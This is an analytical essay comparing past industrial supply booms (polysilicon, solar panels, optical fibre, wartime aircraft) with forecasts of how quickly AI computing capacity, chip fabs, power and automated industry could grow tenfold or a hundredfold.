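The spare capacity ran out in 2004, when Germany raised its guaranteed payments for solar electricity and demand jumped. A 1999 study for the European Commission had predicted a silicon shortage around 2005. But refiners wanted long contracts from customers before adding capacity, and solar companies saw no reason to sign them while silicon was cheap. The German refiner Wacker offered to expand for solar customers in 2003, but too few accepted.

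Refiners also remembered the last slump, when chipmakers held "reverse auctions" in which suppliers competed over the phone to offer the lowest price, according to Silicon Valley Watcher's *Polysilicon shortage squeezing solar semi industries*. A new plant cost about $200 million and took three years to build.

Solar-grade silicon cost about $24 a kilogram in 2003. By 2008 contract prices had passed $200, and that April the spot price, for immediate delivery, peaked at $475. Solar panel prices had been falling for about 40 years, and The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) attributed the end of that decline to expensive silicon.

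Polysilicon supply was slow to respond, and then grew far too much. Refiners made about 28,000 tonnes for chip and solar companies in 2004. In 2008 they shipped 43,901 tonnes, according to the trade association SEMI's count in PV Tech's *Polysilicon shipments fueled by solar industry demand in 2008*. Supply had grown only 12% a year while the price rose many times over. In 2011 refiners made about 288,000 tonnes of solar-grade silicon alone, according to the European Commission's *PV Status Report 2012*. These counts come from different organisations, so the growth rates are rough, but output evidently grew more than sixfold in the three years after the price peaked.

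Meanwhile, solar companies reduced the silicon they needed per watt. Thinner wafers cut Deutsche Solar's needs to about 12 grams per watt in early 2005, and the industry average was about 7 grams by 2011. Panels that used thin films instead of silicon wafers rose from 6% of the market in 2005 to 16–20% in 2009.

Most of the new refiners were Chinese. *Déjà vu on the polysilicon market* (Bernreuter, 2024) reports that China had two polysilicon makers in 2005 and 41 in 2010. Their plants were often tiny, but together they produced enough to flood the market. The silicon made in 2011 could have supplied 41 gigawatts of panels. The world made about 35 gigawatts of panels that year, and only about 85% of those used silicon wafers, so roughly a quarter of the silicon was surplus.

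The spot price had fallen to about $20 by August 2012, 96% below its peak, though buyers with contracts were still paying around $30. More than 40 plants closed between late 2010 and early 2013, according to Bernreuter Research's *Why China dominates the global polysilicon market*. The financial crisis had helped to start the price fall, but demand for solar panels never collapsed. Panel production grew by more than 35% in 2011, but refiners had built for even faster growth.

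The same thing happened a decade later. Polysilicon fell to $6.75 a kilogram in June 2020, after refiners stopped adding capacity, and rose to $39 in August 2022. By April 2024 it was below $7 again. PV Tech's *Polysilicon sector could see shortage by 2028 if leaders cut production* quotes a forecast that Chinese prices will hardly rise above $5 through 2027, and that plant closures could then cause the next shortage.

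Today's memory shortage began in much the same way. Suppliers stopped building after a slump, and a new customer grew faster than they expected. If memory follows the same course, customers who have signed five-year contracts at today's prices may regret them. But the markets differ in two important ways.

Solar companies had little money to spare and suffered most from high polysilicon prices, while chipmakers, who use little silicon per dollar of sales, kept buying about as much as before. In the memory market, AI companies are both the fast-growing customers and the rich ones, so high prices slow their growth less. New suppliers are also less likely to end the memory shortage, or to cause a glut as large as polysilicon's in 2011, because a competitive memory fab costs many billions of dollars, whereas dozens of newcomers could afford a small polysilicon plant.

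### Solar panels since 2004

Demand for solar panels grew about a hundredfold in 15 years. Bernreuter's *Why the pork cycle has returned to the polysilicon market* puts average market growth at 59% a year from 2004 to 2011 and 20% a year from 2012 through 2019. At those rates, the first tenfold increase took five years and the second about nine and a half. Growth has picked up since 2020.

Solar panel makers could expand in small steps. Motech, a Taiwanese company, started with a 3.5-megawatt factory in 2000 and made about a gigawatt of solar cells in 2011. JA Solar, in China, began production in April 2006, eleven months after its founding, and could make 2.8 gigawatts a year by the end of 2011. Each new production line was much like the one before, so a company could open one, start earning money and order the next. World output rose from 7.3 gigawatts in 2008 (Jäger-Waldau, *PV Status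 Report 2009*) to about 35 gigawatts in 2011.

Governments created much of the demand through subsidies, including guaranteed payments for solar electricity. The guarantees protected the panels' owners but not the manufacturers. Companies planned to have 80 gigawatts of manufacturing capacity by the end of 2012, while analysts estimated the market at 28 to 35 gigawatts. Q-Cells, a German company that was one of the largest cell makers, filed for insolvency in April 2012, and dozens of other companies failed, closed plants or shrank.

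### How much did falling costs help?

A rooftop solar system in Germany cost 65% less in 2012 than in 2006. Ten times as many systems therefore cost only 3.5 times as much, which made tenfold growth far easier to finance.

Some of this saving probably came from the growth itself. Theodore Wright, who later headed American aircraft production during the war, proposed in 1936 that the cost of a plane falls in a regular way as a factory makes more of them:

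unit cost = c₀ × Z^(−b)

In this relationship, called a learning curve, Z is the number of units made so far, c₀ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly the unit cost falls as Z grows. If each doubling of Z cuts the unit cost by 20%, a tenfold increase cuts it by about half and a hundredfold increase by 77%.

Learning curves are easy to misread because costs also fall for reasons other than experience. Suppose a product gets 10% cheaper every year, however much of it companies make. Suppose also that demand would grow 20% a year at a constant price, and that each 1% cut in price adds 1% to sales. Output then grows about 30% a year. A learning curve fitted to these figures would show costs falling 21% with each doubling of cumulative output, even though experience had no effect.

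The war offers a better test, because orders depended mainly on battles and rose and fell sharply. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied more than 500 military products in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020) and found that about half of the fall in costs came from experience and half from the passage of time. The journal version (2022) reports similar proportions. The effect of experience varied widely between products.

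This suggests that an industry's costs fall less for the same growth when it expands quickly. Suppose costs would halve while total production to date grows tenfold over five years, with experience and time contributing equally. If the same growth takes two and a half years, costs fall by only about 40%, because the part of the decline that depends on time has half as long to occur.

More encouragingly, Ilzetzki found that when changes in military strategy raised an aircraft plant's orders by 1%, its output per hour of work rose by about a third of a percent within a year. The gains were largest at plants already working close to their limits. Those plants improved their production methods, sent more work to subcontractors and found ways to reduce absenteeism. TSMC's suppliers may find similar gains under pressure.

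### Optical fibre, 1996 to 2001

The fibre boom went wrong mainly because companies overestimated demand. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. Traffic grew that fast only briefly in the mid-1990s and then roughly doubled each year. Over four years, it would grow about 25,000-fold at the first rate and 16-fold at the second.

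No single figure measures how much fibre-optic capacity grew. Companies laid new cables, put more strands in each one because digging the trench was the expensive part, and fitted equipment that sent many colours of light through the same strand. This equipment let cables already in the ground carry far more data than their owners had planned. Most of the new fibre was still unused in 2001.

Prices for long-distance capacity fell steeply, and heavily indebted companies such as Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Their cables carried other companies' internet traffic for many years afterwards. An AI building could also stay in use after its first owner goes bankrupt, but chips lose their value much faster than fiber-optic cable.

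### The four cases compared

| | Warplanes (US) | Polysilicon | Solar panels | Optical fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1939–1944 | 2004–2011 | 2004–2019 | 1996–2001 |
| Growth in yearly output | 56- to 105-fold | solar grade 36-fold, all grades about 11-fold | about 100-fold | no single measure |
| Average growth per year | 2.2 to 2.5 times | solar grade 1.7 times, all grades 1.4 times | 1.6 times to 2011, then 1.2 times | traffic roughly doubled |
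| Size relative to the economy | 10% of pre-war US GDP | about 0.02% of world output in 2011 | under 0.1% of world output in 2010 | all US telecom investment was roughly 1% of GDP |
| Converted or new plant | both, after longer shifts; government paid almost 90% | spare chip-industry capacity, then new plants | mostly new, in small lines | new cables, plus better equipment on existing ones |
| Prices | unit costs fell | $24 a kilogram in 2003, $475 in 2008, $20 in 2012 | German rooftop systems fell 65% in six years | fell steeply |
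| What followed | orders stopped in 1945 | glut, closures and a new shortage | bankruptcies, but continued growth | bankruptcies; others used the cables |

Only the warplane programme combined very fast growth with a large share of the economy, and the government was willing to pay almost any price for it. The government also stopped civilian car production in early 1942, which immediately freed factories and workers, whereas AI companies have to outbid other customers. The solar industry was tiny by comparison, so it could grow many times over before it strained the supply of anything except silicon.

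### Which of AI's suppliers can grow like this?

Data centres are the best placed to grow this fast. Builders can repeat the same design and open a site in phases, similar to how solar panel makers added production lines. They can also convert old buildings, and large customers sign leases before construction ends. Getting more grid connections, permits and electricians is harder.

Production of EUV tools is much harder to increase. The tools are standard products, but no other industry has a plant that could switch to making them. During the Second World War, Chevrolet made engines under licence from Pratt & Whitney, and Goodyear made planes under licence from Chance Vought. ASML could in theory license its designs too, but a new supplier would still have to learn to make the mirrors.

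ASML plans to make about 2.5 times as many EUV tools in 2028 as in 2025. That is growth of about 36% a year, close to the rate for total polysilicon output between 2004 and 2011. At that rate, yearly production would take seven and a half years to grow tenfold. AI doesn't need that many new tools, because chipmakers keep their old ones and chips improve. But chipmakers can't add shifts as the aircraft plants did, because their EUV tools already run day and night.

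Fabs most resemble polysilicon plants, since they take years to build and can all open at once after a shortage. But fabs are far more expensive, which keeps most newcomers out. Customers' contracts and deposits cover part of the risk, but nobody has offered to pay 90% of the cost of TSMC's expansion.

How quickly power generation can grow depends on the technology. Companies can convert jet and ship engines to generate electricity, but large gas turbines need blades from a few specialised foundries. The solar industry, by contrast, has a lot of spare capacity left from its last boom. In 2024 Bernreuter expected refiners to be able to make about 4.8 million tonnes of solar-grade silicon a year by 2026, when the world would need at most 2.75 million. The difference would be enough for roughly 1,000 gigawatts of panels.

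If AI companies added 60 gigawatts of IT capacity a year and powered all of it with solar, they would need about 300 gigawatts of panels. Somebody would still have to make the panels and batteries and find the land, and silicon refiners have cut production. American law bars products that contain silicon from Xinjiang, and in 2024 silicon from outside China cost about three times as much as Chinese silicon, so the data centres that need the most power can't make full use of the silicon surplus.

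## How soon do forecasters expect the next tenfold and hundredfold?

If AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2026, it will pass ten times its present level in mid-2029 and a hundred times at the end of 2031. Several forecasters expect growth to slow before then, but they disagree about when and by how much. Some forecast the world's total capacity, while others forecast the size of the largest single training run. Forecasters have underestimated this industry before.

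### Two earlier forecasts

Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. In *AI and Compute*, a paper for the Georgetown University think tank CSET, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated that if this growth continued, a single training run would cost more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026 at Google's cloud prices. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. By the end of 2025, one run would also need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

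They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, or had already broken, and they were right. If compute had kept growing 11.5-fold a year, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used about a thousand times as much as Grok 4 did. Growth slowed only to about fivefold a year, however, and Grok 4 still used some 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier.

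Lohn and Musser expected AI developers to rely more on better algorithms and less on scale. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Neither paper predicted how much companies would spend. Lohn and Musser used the Apollo programme, at 2.2% of GDP a year, as an extreme comparison for the cost of one model. Five cloud companies' capital spending has now passed that share of GDP, though it pays for far more than one model.

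Their estimate of chip supply was more than ten times too high. They thought about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, but Nvidia, with around 80% of the market, shipped only 2.64 million in 2022, according to Epoch AI. This hardly affected their conclusion, because at 11.5-fold annual growth a tenfold error moves the date by about a year. At 1.5-fold annual growth, the same error would move it by almost six years, so forecasts of slow growth depend much more on accurate starting figures.

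In 2024 Epoch AI estimated what suppliers could build by 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, ten thousand times GPT-4's, would probably be possible. Power would allow runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 operations and chips 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. Most of the assumptions behind those ranges have turned out too low:

| | Epoch AI's assumption in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
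| Power for American AI data centres | about 30 GW by 2030 | probably passed 30 GW in 2026 |
| Output of AI processors | grows 30–100% a year | AI's wafer use slightly more than doubled in 2025 |
| AI's share of leading-edge wafers | about 20% up to 2030 | about 10% in 2025, perhaps 25% or more in 2026 |
| TSMC's packaging capacity | grows 60% a year | slightly more than doubled in both 2024 and 2025, on average |

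The power estimate was wrong because Epoch AI assumed that AI would get only what other users left over. It expected American data centres of every kind to grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90 in 2030, with other uses needing 60 of those and leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI also noted that AI companies might outbid other users or pay for new power plants, and they did both.

The chip estimate has held up better. Epoch AI's median forecast was that one company would have 100 million H100-equivalents for a training run, within a range of 20 to 400 million. If that company owned a quarter of the world's AI chips and used 80% of them for the run, the world would need about 500 million. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year from 17.1 million in early 2026, it would reach that total in late 2029.

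It is less clear that training runs are on schedule. The largest on Epoch AI's list is still the one for Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. To reach 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2030, developers would need a run 400 times as large within about four years. They seldom publish the size of their runs, so larger ones may already exist. The news site Transformer attributes the pause partly to a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told the site that a run twice the size of Grok 4's would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work.

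### What happens when budgets stop growing?

Vladimir Nesov expected growth in the largest training systems to slow from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year once budgets levelled off and computing power grew only because chips got cheaper. He compared the 24,000 A100 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022, the clusters of 100,000 H100s used in 2024, and the 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips planned for Abilene in 2026. Computing power rises about 160-fold over those four years, mostly because of higher spending. A 2024 cluster cost $4–5 billion, and Abilene's computing equipment costs $22–28 billion.

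At that pace, a system in 2028 would cost $140 billion, which Nesov thought just about possible, and would be 2,000 times as powerful as GPT-4's. If budgets then stayed flat, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

The commenter romeo expected new fabs to raise AI chip output 1.3-fold a year and better chips to add another factor of 1.2, which together give his long-run figure of 1.56. Over 22 years, growing 1.56-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold produces an 18,000-fold increase instead of a 1,600-fold one.

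romeo suspected that Nesov's method was too pessimistic because it kept chipmakers' profit margins fixed. Nesov replied that removing those margins could save at most 60% of a system's cost, which is worth only 2.8 years of progress. But he gave up the assumption of flat budgets. The biggest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and by 2025 a hyperscaler could afford about $80 billion a year. Allowing for similar growth after an AI bust, he put the largest system of 2050 at $840 billion instead of $140 billion. Budgets would then grow about 1.1-fold a year and computing power about 1.55-fold.

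romeo accepted that his own numbers might be too high. Since each adjusted or doubted a rough guess after seeing the other's, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. It also applies only if AI does not transform the economy before 2045, which Nesov did not particularly expect. Nor did he expect smooth growth. He predicted "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level.

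Another commenter thought even 1.4 might be too high, arguing that chips improve because companies keep increasing their research spending, which will level off if chip sales do. Nesov answered that computing has kept getting cheaper for decades and that today's enormous chip budgets have yet to produce most of their technical results. He agreed that if the improvement did stop, the slowdown would be worse than he had described.

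Nesov later thought that 2-gigawatt training sites were more likely than 5-gigawatt ones in 2028, and expected the 5-gigawatt sites in 2029–2031. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives the same schedule and predicts that fast growth will end once each leading AI company has about 10 gigawatts, half of it for training.

Companies are ahead of that schedule. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, it would rise from about one gigawatt in September 2026 to five in the second half of 2028 and nine in spring 2029. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, use two million chips and cost $200 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have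 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expects to pass 10 in 2027. If it does, either the slowdown will start earlier than the forum post predicts or investors will pay for more capacity than Nesov thought.

### The forecasts as dates

Dean's *Compute Forecast* for *AI 2027* has so far underestimated the world's stock of AI compute, which grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 rather than the 2.25-fold he forecast. His forecast for the largest single training runs looks too high. He expected a run of 10^28 operations by late 2026, twenty times as many as Grok 4's training used, and no developer has announced anything close.

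Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, argues that investment, chips, energy and data can stay on trend until 2030. It lists three likely reasons for departing from the trend: a change in what investors or regulators will allow, shortages of chips or power, and AI that automates much of its own research. In the same month, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecast that longer lead times would soon slow the growth of compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI still expected training runs to follow their trend through 2030, with compute growing fivefold a year and costs growing 3.5-fold. At those rates, a training run with 100 times the compute would cost about 36 times as much.

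The dates below follow from the forecasters' growth rates and are not dates that they gave themselves. All start from the end of 2026.

| What grows | Assumption | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's current trend | mid-2029 | end of 2031 |
| Total capacity | 2.25-fold a year through 2027, then wafers limit chip output (Dean) | spring 2030 | mid-2034 |
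| Total capacity | current trend through 2028, then additions grow 1.56-fold a year (romeo) | mid-2029 | early 2034 |
| Largest training system | 3.55-fold a year to 2028, then 1.4-fold (Nesov's first forecast) | late 2028 | about 2035 |
| Largest training system | 3.55-fold a year to 2028, then 1.55-fold (Nesov with growing budgets) | late 2028 | about 2033 |
| Largest training run | fivefold a year, Epoch AI's trend | mid-2028 | late 2029 |

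A slowdown that begins after 2028 barely delays the tenfold increase in total capacity, because most of the chips needed for it will already be in place. It delays the hundredfold increase by more than two years. If annual additions immediately slowed to 1.56-fold growth a year, total capacity would take about four years to grow tenfold and nine to grow a hundredfold.

These forecasts depend on recent data. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* still put the doubling time of the world's AI computing capacity at seven months. At that rate, the hundredfold increase would come about a year sooner than on the current trend.

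The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in the progress of AI's abilities, not in the supply of chips. Developers have recently improved their models by giving them more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, and by letting them compute longer before answering. Ord thinks reinforcement learning can grow about tenfold before it uses as much compute as the earlier stage of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. But reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and computing longer makes every answer more expensive. He therefore expects extra compute to matter less than before, perhaps half as much. This would slow the growth of hardware only if disappointed investors stopped paying for it.

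### Old chips and better chips

Keeping chips longer would raise total computing capacity, but only slightly while growth is fast. If annual additions grow 2.5-fold a year, using chips for six years instead of three makes the stock only 6% larger, because most chips are new. The gain is 30% if additions grow 1.5-fold a year, and 100% if they stay constant. Longer use would therefore partly offset a slump in additions, as long as owners have spare power for less efficient chips.

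Faster chip improvement would matter much more. If output grows 1.3-fold a year and chips improve 1.2-fold, annual additions take 5.2 years to grow tenfold, compared with 3.1 years if chips improve 1.6-fold.

Lohn and Musser's paper shows the risk of assuming that chips will stop improving. It reported that the A100 offered only 5% more basic calculation per dollar than a 2017 chip, and that most recent gains came from using less precise numbers, which could not go on for long. Yet the compute that a dollar buys has kept growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

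AI could also help design better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes this from AI that only improves its own software and from AI that automates the whole supply chain. Existing fabs can make the better chips, so computing capacity could rise years before robots could build new fabs.

### Could AI build its own factories?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, an Oxford research institute, think automation could speed up physical industry enormously. *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. AI first directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology the robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, microscopic machines build things almost atom by atom. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson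 and MacAskill, discusses the case for an economy that doubles every week.

All this assumes AI that can do essentially all human mental work, which many call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes the same assumption. He tests the yearly doubling with US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. At present a new factory is little use without people to staff it, so the economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. An automated economy could make its own workers and reinvest nearly everything. Binder calculates that it could double its output about every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. If it reinvested only half of what it produced, it would double every 20 months.

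Getting started would take much longer, because robots and the machines to make them are scarce. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

If chip output doubled every year and chips improved 1.3-fold annually, the compute added each year would grow 2.6-fold, almost exactly the current rate. Automation on this scale would therefore not speed up the growth of AI computing capacity, but would let it continue at the present rate after AI had used up the chip capacity it could take from other customers.

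The averages in industry tables also don't show when one company is the only supplier, as Zeiss is for the mirrors in EUV tools. On a similar worry about human labour, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could help. But that works only if they can learn the job, and fewer than a thousand people may have the skills Zeiss needs.

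Some readers think Hadshar and Davidson are too cautious. Their estimate for AI-directed workers depends on how far the best workers outperform the average. David Manheim objects that they assume workers' performance follows a bell curve, when a few people may be many times better than everyone else. AI that taught everyone to work like those few could raise output by much more than they estimate.

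A Samsung engineer who develops AI for an American fab is far more pessimistic in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. The engineer estimates that even AI that did all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of leading-edge chip capacity only from 14% a year to about 17–18% over the next two or three years. Engineers would still have to run real wafers through the months-long process to find out why chips fail, and concrete for new fabs would still need about a month to reach full strength. Robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything in a modern fab except maintenance and repairs.

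The engineer calls the size of the effect a guess. The post also says in places that ASML ships 65 EUV tools a quarter, when it ships about that many a year. But the general point fits results from existing fabs, where AI has raised equipment throughput by only 3–5%. If chips also improve 1.35-fold a year, the engineer's faster growth shortens the time to a tenfold increase in annual additions only from 5.3 years to about 5.

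Binder and the engineer disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. The engineer is writing about the next two or three years, when Binder also expects the machines for an automated economy to be scarce, and they differ mainly over what happens afterwards. The engineer would take AGI's effect on manufacturing more seriously if AGI helped ASML raise production from about 65 EUV tools a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's current plan, which doesn't assume AGI, is for about 110 in 2028.

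Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates that a humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and that the world makes perhaps 10,000 a year. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as it did for solar energy, a robot would cost about $11,000 once production reached ten million a year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, also examine physical constraints on production: how long robot factories take to build and whether there will be enough parts. At least at first, robot makers would compete with AI companies for chips, power equipment and construction workers.

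Automation on this scale will probably come too late for the next tenfold increase. On Binder's figures, if AGI arrived at the end of 2028, electricity generation would first double around the end of 2032. That could still help with a hundredfold increase, which would otherwise take until about 2034 on the slower forecasts.

### Progress on a fixed number of chips

AI can keep improving while hardware grows slowly, because researchers find ways to get more from each chip. Lohn and Musser report that recognising images to the same standard took a twenty-fifth as much computation in 2018 as in 2012. More recently, according to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of that drop came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so it overstates the progress in software.

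If AI takes over this research, software could start to improve itself. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says this depends on whether doubling the research effort, with the same chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can double the quality again. If it yields only 0.8 of a doubling, the next round yields 0.64 and the effect fades. Estimates from past research leave both outcomes possible, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that doubling the effort more than doubles the quality.

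Researchers usually have to train models to test their ideas, which also takes chips. A hardware slowdown would therefore probably slow software progress too. The size of the effect depends on how many good ideas researchers can test on small models.
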